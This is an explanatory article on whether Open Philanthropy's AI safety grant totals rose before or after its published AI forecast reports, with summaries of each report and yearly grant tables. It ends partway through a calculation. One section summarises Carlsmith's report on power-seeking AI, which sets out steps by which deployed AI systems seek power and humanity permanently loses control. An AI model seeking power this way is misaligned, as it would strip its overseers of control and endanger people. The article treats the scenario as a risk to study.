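# Open Philanthropy's yearly AI grant spending and the dates of its AI forecast reports

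## The funder, its AI grants and the question of timing

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a philanthropic organisation that researches causes, picks recipients and directs other people's money to them. Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The causes include malaria, farm animal welfare, housing policy and, since 2015, the safety of artificial intelligence. The AI safety grants support technical research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control, work on AI policy, and training people for both. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants in this field, calls the organisation "the biggest funder in the space by far".

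Between 2020 and 2023, the organisation also published long reports forecasting when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world and how fast it might advance from there. Its AI budget grew over the years as well, raising the question of whether the increases came before or after the reports. The relevant period runs from 2015, when the AI grants began, to late 2026.

### Why the order matters

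A funder that commissions forecasts to guide its giving should change its giving after reading them. If the forecasts show that powerful AI is closer than the funder had thought, safety work becomes more urgent and the budget should rise. But a funder that had already decided to spend might also want forecasts to justify the decision to colleagues, donors and critics. The budget would then rise before the reports came out.

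The order of events cannot prove either account, because the two differ over what the funder would have done if the forecasts had come out the other way. An increase in spending that comes after a report may have nothing to do with it, since AI systems improved quickly over these years, and a funder also spends more when it hires more staff or finds better applicants. A report may still have influenced an increase that came before it, because the forecasters and the grantmakers worked in the same organisation and could discuss drafts long before publication. Some people did both jobs. Ajeya Cotra, for example, wrote one of the reports and later managed the grants for technical AI safety research, as Open Philanthropy noted in its review of 2024.

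Dates can still be evidence against the claim that the forecasts drove spending. If the budget had reached its full size before anyone began work on a forecast, the forecast could hardly have caused the increase. The claim would also be weaker if the budget had stayed flat for years after the last report.

The funder held an opinion about AI's arrival well before it published the long reports. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, set it out in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which announced a plan to make AI risk a major priority that year. He put the chance of world-transforming AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He found surveys of experts weak and relied more on long conversations with a few technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote that without this view, AI would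 probably still have been one of the funder's causes, but not as high a priority. So a rough forecast was already influencing the funder's priorities in 2016, and the later reports could only confirm or revise it.

A forecast also does not lead to grants by itself. Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on how to use AI for safety work and an actual funding plan.

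### Where the money comes from

The organisation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. It began as GiveWell Labs, chose the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its people worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025).

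Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. By November 2025 the organisation had helped them give more than $4 billion across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). AI grants can rise simply because Good Ventures decides to spend faster on everything. Expectations about AI could also affect the overall pace of giving. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster because transformative AI seemed nearer, and said the answer would depend heavily on finding projects that could use the money well.

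Other donors supplied about 15% of the funds that the organisation raised or directed in 2024, and their contribution more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. Because of this shift, the organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Below, "Open Philanthropy" refers to the organisation up to that date and "Coefficient Giving" to the organisation since.

### How a grant comes about

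Staff, rather than applicants, usually initiate Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy hired program officers, each responsible for one field, and expected them to find good people and projects through their own contacts. In early 2025 it still had no standard application form, although some teams ran open calls for proposals.

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual stages of making a grant. An investigator talks to a possible recipient and, if interested, writes a short note so that senior staff can decide whether the idea deserves more work, though some teams skip this step. The investigation typically takes one to three months and covers the planned work, its likely difficulties and what the recipient would do with larger or smaller sums. The investigator then makes the case in writing to a manager and senior leadership, who decide within a week or two whether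 to give "conditional approval".

Conditional approval is in practice the decision to fund a grant, although it is not the final legal step. Open Philanthropy generally recommends the grant to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the partner makes its own legal checks and pays. This is why Open Philanthropy's older documents refer to "recommending" a grant. The partners almost never refuse. By early 2025 Open Philanthropy had recommended more than 3,500 grants, and over 99.5% of them went through.

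The time needed to make a grant makes any comparison of dates less precise. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy warned that large or complicated grants could take six to nine months or more to investigate, and occasionally another three to six months for formal approval and payment. The slowest grants can therefore take a year or more from first conversation to payment, so a change of mind in one year may show up in the next year's total.

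One of Open Philanthropy's early AI grants went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The institute held a conference on AI in January 2015, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March. Around May, after reading the first applications for Musk's money, its staff told the institute to expect at least $1 million from them as well. They settled on $1,186,000 when the review panel met in late June, and the grant is dated August. They set the amount by working out which strong proposals Musk's money would leave unfunded and covering those. In its published rationale, Open Philanthropy was no more specific about timing than to call it plausible that AI would match humans at a wide range of tasks "sometime this century".

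This system relies heavily on individual judgement. Helen Toner, who ran the grantmaking process, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* (2016) that the funder wanted as few decision-makers as possible for each grant. A March 2017 update set out a "50/40/10 rule" based on this idea. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of a program officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% was at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks. Under this rule, one officer's beliefs about AI could lead to a good deal of spending before the organisation as a whole shared them, or fail to do so even after it did.

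By 2026 the process was much quicker, and the lag between decision and grant was shorter than at the start of the period. A typical grant needed active approval from one person besides the main investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In one case, Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

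### What counts as an AI grant

Until it changed its name, Open Philanthropy kept a public grants database. Each entry gives a title, recipient, amount, date and focus area, which is the funder's label for the grant's field. The main AI label was "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

The labels in Open Philanthropy's grant database are a rough guide to what the grants funded. Open Philanthropy filed its 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute under the AI label, but filed four later grants for the institute's general support, totaling $550,000, under "Global Catastrophic Risks". A search by the AI label alone would miss those four grants.

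The same problem arises on a much larger scale with capacity building, which means grants to train and connect people who want to work on catastrophic risks. Typical recipients run courses, research mentorships or career advice. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* describes a programme that focuses especially on AI and biosecurity (the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks). The programme was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", and its page listed more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million. Many of these grants concern AI but are classified under a different label, so anyone who adds up the funder's AI spending has to decide whether to include them.

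The database also generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Not every grant gets its own page, and Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* explains that some pages appear late because a recipient has asked for a delay or staff have a backlog. When it changed its name, the organisation also turned its focus areas into funds open to outside donors. Each fund now shows its own selection of grants, replacing the single central list. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* takes its figure for AI grants from two of these funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities.

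### Committed and annualised totals

Two people who count the same grants can still get different totals for the same year. For a hypothetical grant of $10 million over five years, a committed total includes all $10 million in the year of approval, while an annualised total includes $2 million in each of the five years.

Suppose that the funder then makes a renewal grant, a new grant to an existing recipient, often as the old one runs out. If this one is also for $10 million over five years, the first six years look like this:

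| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed total | $10m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10m |
| Annualised total | $2m | $2m | $2m | $2m | $2m | $2m |

Spending jumps in year 6 on the committed measure but doesn't change on the annualised measure, which matches the recipient's steady yearly income. If a forecast report had come out in year 5, the committed figures would wrongly suggest that the funder had responded to it. Annualising can also mislead. If the $10 million in year 1 was a bold new bet, the annualised figure would show only $2 million that year and hide how much the funder had committed at once. Committed totals follow the funder's decisions more closely, and annualised totals are closer to the level of work the money supports, but neither shows when the recipient gets paid.

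Committed totals are easy to compute from the database because each entry has one date and one full amount. Annualised totals also require the length of each grant, which has to be found elsewhere. The choice between the two methods matters more as grants grow. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported a renewal of $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That grant adds $68 million to the committed total for one year, or a little under $23 million to the annualised total for each of three years.

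A funder could also go on spending on a line of work for a while after losing interest in it. In guidance for recipients, Coefficient Giving says that when it decides not to renew a renewable grant, it often pays one more year at the same annual level as an "exit grant".

### Transformative AI and the two kinds of forecast

The forecasts concern what Open Philanthropy calls transformative AI, which Karnofsky defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, without their help, in developing a technology that sets off such a transition. It could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, in 2016, at about the cost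 of human workers. Or a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself be the main cause of the transition.

The bar for "transformative AI" is very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained mildly that most people who read the definition took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. To correct them, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, which showed that the change following the industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. But AI need not match people at everything to count as transformative. It could qualify by speeding up science alone, so a date for transformative AI may be earlier than a date for AI that can do whatever a human can.

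A timeline report estimates when transformative AI, or something close to it, will arrive. A takeoff report estimates how fast AI will go from automating part of human cognitive work to automating all of it. An early arrival date is a reason to spend sooner, because research and training have less time to produce results. A fast takeoff is a reason to spend early even if the date is far off, because a funder that waited for obvious signs of danger would have little time to act on them.

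## What the forecast reports estimated and when they appeared

### The view in 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. Several of the later reports also gave a figure for 2036, so they can be compared with his forecast fairly directly. His 10% was a lower bound, though, not a best estimate. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or higher, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or higher. He also wrote that there was "no solid basis" for any estimate.

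In the most useful survey Karnofsky knew of, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked leading AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs. The median year they gave for a 10% chance was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that most of them had answered without much thought. He put more trust in his advisers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, young researchers who worked with three colleagues on a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. The list was not clearly long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's combined guesses suggested at least a 10% chance within 20 years. Karnofsky wrote that a longer list or lower guesses could have changed his mind. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat over the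 same period.

Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the same month, described AI as a larger "bet" that year than any other focus area, though not necessarily in terms of funding. AI's high priority in 2016 therefore might not show up immediately in the grant totals.

### The reports by date

Four staff members wrote the reports. The first three came out in 2020: David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, on economic growth since prehistory; Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*; and Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. In 2021, Tom Davidson released *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, and Carlsmith released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which is about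 the danger from AI rather than when it will arrive. Cotra moved her estimated dates earlier in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* followed in 2023.

| Made public | Report | Main result | Compared with the 2016 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Roodman, long-run growth | Projected growth "explodes" around 2047, give or take 16 years | No date for AI |
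| September 2020 | Carlsmith, brain computation | 10¹⁵ operations a second probably enough to match the brain | No date for AI |
| September 2020 | Cotra, biological anchors | About 15% by 2036, median about 2050 | Consistent, somewhat nearer |
| March 2021 | Davidson, semi-informative priors | 8% by 2036 | Slightly further, for a more demanding kind of AI |
| April 2021 | Carlsmith, power-seeking AI | About 5% risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 | A risk estimate, not a forecast of dates |
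| June 2021 | Davidson, explosive growth | Growth above 30% a year plausible this century | No date for AI |
| August 2022 | Cotra, update | 35% by 2036, median about 2040 | Much nearer |
| January 2023 (draft), June 2023 (final) | Davidson, takeoff speeds | About 3 years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them | A new question, with a short answer |

### Economic growth since prehistory

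Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world economy makes in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at about $74 trillion. On average, the economy has grown faster as it has become larger. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Growth at a fixed percentage cannot produce that pattern, so Roodman fitted a model in which the growth rate itself can rise with the size of the economy. He added random shocks to represent events such as plagues, wars and inventions. Projected forward from 2019, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

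Roodman read the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could spike or collapse, not as a prediction of infinite output in 2047, which is impossible. He concluded that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI.

Technology causes the acceleration. If the world doubles its workers, skills and factories, output doubles. If it also doubles its stock of useful ideas, output quadruples, and the next generation has four times as much to invest in people, factories and research.

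There are good reasons not to rely on the date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and jokingly predicted an infinite number of people on Friday, 13 November 2026. The rate of population growth peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. Economic growth after 1990 was also slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts from earlier data. He used no evidence about AI systems, so his work gave no reason to think AI was nearer or further away than it had seemed in 2016. It did offer some support for taking seriously the idea of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution within a few decades, since that would fit the long-run record.

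Davidson took up the same subject a year later. He called growth "explosive" if world output rose by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Growth in the richest countries has been steady for more than a century, which is evidence against such an acceleration. Davidson explained this steadiness by a change in family size. For most of history, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke when families in rich countries began to have fewer children. He argued that AI systems able to do human work could restore it, because extra output would pay for more of them and they could do research in turn. He judged explosive growth plausible this century but far from certain, since tasks that resist automation could hold back the whole economy. His conclusion increased the potential importance of AI but did not change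 the 2016 estimate of when it would arrive.

### How much computation the brain needs

Carlsmith asked how powerful a computer must be to do what the human brain does, given the right software. He measured power in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate.

The method Carlsmith trusted most counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and he assumed that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If representing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, a computer would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

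Another method, which scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, gave much less consistent estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina does 10⁹ calculations a second, which scales up to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire use far more computation, and scaling up from them gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. A third method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit, and the fourth uses the amount of communication within the brain.

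Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. In 2020, a chip costing about $10,000 could already perform 10¹⁴ a second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. So hardware in the right range existed. He warned against concluding that AI as capable as the brain was near, because someone still has to create the software. In machine learning that means training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go, played about five million games against itself during training.

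### Biological anchors

Cotra's report used the estimate of the brain's computation to forecast when transformative AI could be developed. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the techniques of 2020, and then estimated when someone would be able to afford that much.

For the first half she drew on several quantities from biology, the "anchors" of the title. Her main calculation multiplies three terms:

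training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the AI uses for each "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person does in one second. Cotra put it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, because she thought engineers in 2020 were somewhat less efficient designers than evolution. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. The last term, K × P^α, is the number of training examples. She assumed that it grows a little less than proportionally with P, with α at about 0.8.

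She had the most trouble with H, the "effective horizon length", which is how long the AI has to act before it can learn whether it did well. A system that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost at once, but one that has to learn a whole new skill, as a person might over several months, may get one piece of feedback for months of simulated effort. Depending on H, the median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, a factor of ten million.

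Cotra divided 90% of her probability among six hypotheses and assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six were too low.

| Hypothesis | Starting point | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network on the scale of the brain, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome | 10% |
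| Medium horizon | Neural network on the scale of the brain, feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network on the scale of the brain, feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than evolution used | 10% |

The evolution estimate shows how rough some of the inputs were. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over a billion years was about as complex as a tiny worm, performing 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She said she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other, but kept it to cover the case in which machine learning turns out far less efficient than she expected.

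She also ruled out very small compute requirements. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, or would at least be making a lot of money from something close. This adjustment removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and barely changed most of the other hypotheses.

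The second half depends on trends in hardware prices, willingness to spend and algorithmic efficiency, as listed in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which describes how other forecasters judged Cotra's assumptions. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets allow more computation, and better algorithms get more out of it. By combining the trends, Cotra could estimate the largest affordable training run for each future year and the probability that it would be large enough for transformative AI. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than all of evolution had used.

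Using her best guesses, Cotra estimated about a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050, and she gave 2050 as her overall median for transformative AI. The model gave 18% for 2036. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critical review, lists that figure alongside her results of 2% with conservative assumptions and 45% with aggressive ones. Cotra later gave the 2020 result as roughly 15% by 2036.

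Cotra's forecast, the most elaborate of them, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a little above the "at least 10%" that Karnofsky had given in 2016. The difference is larger than it looks, since four of the 20 years had passed. Spread evenly, 10% over the 20 years from 2016 is about 0.5% a year, while 15% over the 16 years from 2020 is about 1%. But 15% was still consistent with "at least 10%", and Cotra's range of 2% to 45% is wide enough to include almost any view the funder might have held beforehand. The case for urgency rested as much on the median as on the 2036 estimate, since the median implied an even chance of transformative AI within 30 years, well within the careers of people then entering the field.

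The report was also only partly independent of the earlier view. Amodei was one of the three advisers behind the 2016 figure. Cotra's project grew out of discussions with him and another technical adviser, Paul Christiano, and Carlsmith's grew out of arguments that Amodei had suggested. Cotra and Carlsmith both stressed that their conclusions were their own, and Carlsmith spoke to many outside scientists. Still, the agreement between the 2016 and 2020 estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if people with no connection to each other had produced them.

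In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called biological anchors the forecast he found most informative for transformative AI. He considered its complexity and many uncertain assumptions to be drawbacks. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisited the method years later, when a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. The forecast had erred toward a later date, so a funder that took the 2020 median at face value would have thought it had more time than it did.

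### A forecast from the record of failure

Davidson's March 2021 report uses almost none of the information that Cotra used. He asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long people had been trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson called the resulting probabilities "semi-informative" because such a person has a little information but no opinion about how impressive current systems are.

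The starting point is a rule by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(n + 2). Counting one try a year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, there had been 64 failures by 2020, which gives a chance of about 1.5% for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

Davidson thought this too generous, because the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. He preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious research projects have succeeded, which gives about 4% by 2036 with the same arithmetic. But calendar years are a crude measure of effort when the number of researchers and the amount of computation are growing quickly. Counting researchers and computation instead raised his central estimate to 8% by 2036. *Red teaming Holden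 Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives his estimates for later dates as 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

Davidson's 8% estimate is below the 2016 minimum of 10%, so his report is the only one in the series that made advanced AI look further away. The difference is small, because 8% over the 15 years from 2021 is a little under 0.6% a year, almost exactly the rate implied by 10% over the 20 years from 2016. His estimate is also for artificial general intelligence, which is harder to achieve than transformative AI, since the latter could come about through science alone. Davidson's long-run estimate differs much more from Cotra's, at only 20% by 2100 compared with her roughly 80%. His method suits readers who distrust all arguments about brains and chips. Even they could not dismiss the possibility of advanced AI within 15 years, and an 8% chance is high enough to matter to a funder concerned with catastrophes.

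### The risk report

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, released as a draft in April 2021, belongs in the series because it concerns the other half of the funder's reasoning. A date matters to a safety funder only if the technology is dangerous. Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, conditional on the ones before:

- by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks (65%);
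- people have strong incentives to build them (80%);
- systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but are attractive to deploy anyway (40%);
- some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%);
- the problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%);
- that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

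The probabilities of these steps multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Only the first step involves a date, and its 65% probability by 2070 is consistent with a median forecast of around 2050. The estimate strengthened the case for spending on AI safety but did not imply that AI would arrive sooner.

### Cotra's update of 2022

The first large change in the expected date came in August 2022, when Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. In two years, the median had become ten years earlier and the chance by 2036 had more than doubled. The 35% chance averages 2.5 percentage points a year over the remaining 14 years, five times the rate implied by the minimum probability given in 2016.

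Her most important reason was that she now thought AI would have to do less. In 2020 she had pictured a system able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research work would be enough. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, but first built systems that made AI research ten times faster, the remaining work would take about one year. Programming also gives quick feedback, so an AI programmer might not need the slow, expensive training that had raised her estimates of H.

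For the same reason, she became less worried about whether AI could learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence that it could, but she now expected that ability to come after less efficient systems had already sped up the research. Progress on some standard tests had also been faster than forecasters expected.

Other evidence suggested longer timelines. New training results suggested that a system of a given size needed more data than Cotra had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. Readers of the update also objected to her main argument, pointing out that much AI research is limited by computing power rather than by the number of researchers, so automating the researchers might not speed it up tenfold. Others noted that her figures left out government regulation, which could delay progress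 by decades. Cotra called her numbers volatile and said that large further changes would not surprise her.

The update was her personal view and did not commit Open Philanthropy to a median of 2040. It is still the clearest sign in the series that someone close to the grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI much sooner than the 2016 forecast required.

### Takeoff speeds

In his last report, Davidson estimated the length of AI takeoff, which he defined as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could put the AI to work profitably within about a year if they made it a priority. Actual automation could therefore lag well behind these milestones if the economy adopted AI slowly.

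Like Cotra, he treated computation as the main driver of progress. He measured it as "effective compute", the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The length of takeoff then depends on how large the gap in effective compute is between the 20% level and the 100% level, and how fast the world crosses it. For example, if the 100% level needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% level, the crossing takes four years if effective compute grows tenfold each year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold.

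Davidson's economic model includes two effects that speed up progress during the crossing and that simple extrapolation of past trends would miss. Once AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it is worth trillions of dollars, so investors have strong reason to pay for much larger training runs. AI also starts to do part of the research that improves chips and algorithms, which makes AI more capable and lets it take over more of that research. The model also includes two effects that slow progress. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and tasks that AI cannot yet do become bottlenecks for those it can. Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions about the gap, the bottlenecks and the returns to research.

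His median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years. He gave roughly a 10% chance that it would take less than three months, 25% less than a year and 80% less than ten years. In most cases, he expected AI to become far more capable than people within a year of full automation.

The 2016 forecast had no number comparable to the three-year estimate, so the estimate did not revise it the way Cotra's update did. It did indicate how little time a funder would have if it waited for obvious signs of danger. Three years is about the length of one large grant, so a funder that began building a field of researchers only once AI could do a fifth of cognitive work would have time for one round of grants, and the people it trained would finish near the end of the three years. The same feedback also makes full automation arrive somewhat earlier than in a forecast, such as the 2020 one,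 that assumes hardware and algorithms improve at the pace of past trends.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of the gap, for which there was little direct evidence. Takeoff could last months if AI needs only slightly more effective compute to go from a fifth of tasks to all of them, or decades if the last tasks are much harder than the first. The focus on computation also leaves out other obstacles, such as shortages of suitable data or experiments that take time.

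### Drafts and publication dates

The table lists the dates the reports were published. Grantmakers could see drafts, so they may have known the results earlier.

The gap is clearest for the biological anchors report. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says Open Philanthropy asked for the report in 2020, but Cotra says she worked on it mainly from about May 2019 to July 2020. Her colleague Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. He mainly criticized its ecumenical approach, which blends rival hypotheses into one forecast. The report's four parts are dated July 2020. After an internal review, Cotra posted them on the discussion site LessWrong on 18 September in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), about five months after Roodman's review and 16 months after work began. She warned that the conclusions did not reflect the funder's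 "institutional view" and asked readers not to spread the main graphs on social media.

Carlsmith's brain report took at least a year. He interviewed the neuroscientist Konrad Kording for it in September 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, 2019). The shorter summary, Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), is dated 8 September 2020, and the full text is dated 11 September. Karnofsky, Cotra, Davidson, Roodman and Muehlhauser commented before publication. Carlsmith described the work as part of a wider effort to answer questions relevant to Open Philanthropy's AI grants, and said Cotra was already using his analysis.

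Davidson had also written software to accompany Roodman's growth model by the time the model came out in June 2020. Open Philanthropy's researchers read and used one another's work on the first three reports for months before any outsider saw the results, and Karnofsky, who had made the 2016 forecast, was among the readers. A grant approved in the summer of 2020 could therefore already reflect Cotra's estimates, although she did not post them until September.

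The public draft of the takeoff report, from January 2023, is a better date to use than the final version, from June 2023, because the draft already made the main result public. Cotra's August 2022 update may have lagged behind her opinions by more than five months. She wrote that her views had changed fairly gradually over two years, and that no sharp change of mind had prompted the update.

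## Yearly totals from the public grants database

Open Philanthropy committed $1.2 million to AI grants in 2015 and about $70 million to $80 million a year from 2021 to 2023. Commitments jumped in 2017 and 2019 because of one very large grant in each year, then fell in 2018 and 2020.

### What goes into the totals

The totals below are for money committed. They include every grant labeled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" in the database. Some versions of the database give a grant several labels, and if this is one of them, the full amount of the grant counts. Grants without this label are excluded, even if they plainly concern AI. Where two copies of the database differ on an amount, the totals use the amount in the later copy. The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

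The entries come from copies that different people made at different times. The GitHub user riceissa (2017) posted one in August 2017 that covers grants up to that July. A filtered copy of Open Philanthropy's database covers 2022, and Good Ventures' list of its own grants covers June 2022 to early 2024. These last two overlap heavily because Good Ventures paid for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended.

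In the table, an asterisk marks a sum of individual entries and a dagger marks an estimate worked out from cumulative figures. Neither is a total that the funder published. A dash means the cumulative figures give no count for the year.

| Year | Total | Grants | Largest grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2m* | 1 | Future of Life Institute, $1.2m |
| 2016 | $6.6m* | 5 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $5.6m |
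| 2017 | $36.0m* by July, at most about $46m† for the year | 5 by July | OpenAI, $30m |
| 2018 | $1m to $11m† | – | Open Phil AI Fellowship, $1.2m |
| 2019 | $60m to $75m† | – | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), $55m |
| 2020 | $10m to $20m† | – | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $7.7m |
| 2021 | $75m to $80m† | – | CSET, $39m and $8m; Center for Human-Compatible AI, $11m; Redwood Research, $9.4m |
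| 2022 | $74.6m* | 52 | Alignment projects using deep learning, $14.5m; Massachusetts Institute of Technology, $13.3m; Redwood Research, $10.7m |
| 2023 | $69.1m* | 61 | RAND, $10.5m and $5.5m; Epoch, $6.9m; OpenMined, $6.0m |
| 2024 | About $65m† | 11 by April | Future House and Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, $2.9m each (by April) |

### Working out 2017 to 2021

The estimates for the middle years start from a running total in March 2019, when Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put Open Philanthropy's AI giving to date at over $110 million, including the $55 million for CSET. The entries up to July 2017 add up to $43.7 million. Subtracting those entries and the CSET grant from the total leaves about $11 million for everything else between August 2017 and early 2019.

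That $11 million is therefore a rough upper limit for the 2018 total. The total can't have been much below $1.2 million, because Open Philanthropy awarded that much to the 2018 class of its AI Fellowship for doctoral students. If almost all the rest of the $11 million was awarded in late 2017, the 2017 total would be about $46 million.

For 2019 to 2021, a trend line helps. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, found 107 AI grants in the database in July 2022. He converted the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 into 2020 dollars and fitted a straight line to them. The line rises by $9.34 million a year and reaches $105 million in 2025, a figure that includes inflation of 1.75% a year. A line fitted this way always passes through the average of its data at the middle year, which here is 2018. Removing the inflation and going back seven years from 2025 therefore gives the average total,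 in millions of dollars:

105 / 1.0175⁵ − 7 × 9.34 ≈ 96.3 − 65.4 ≈ 30.9

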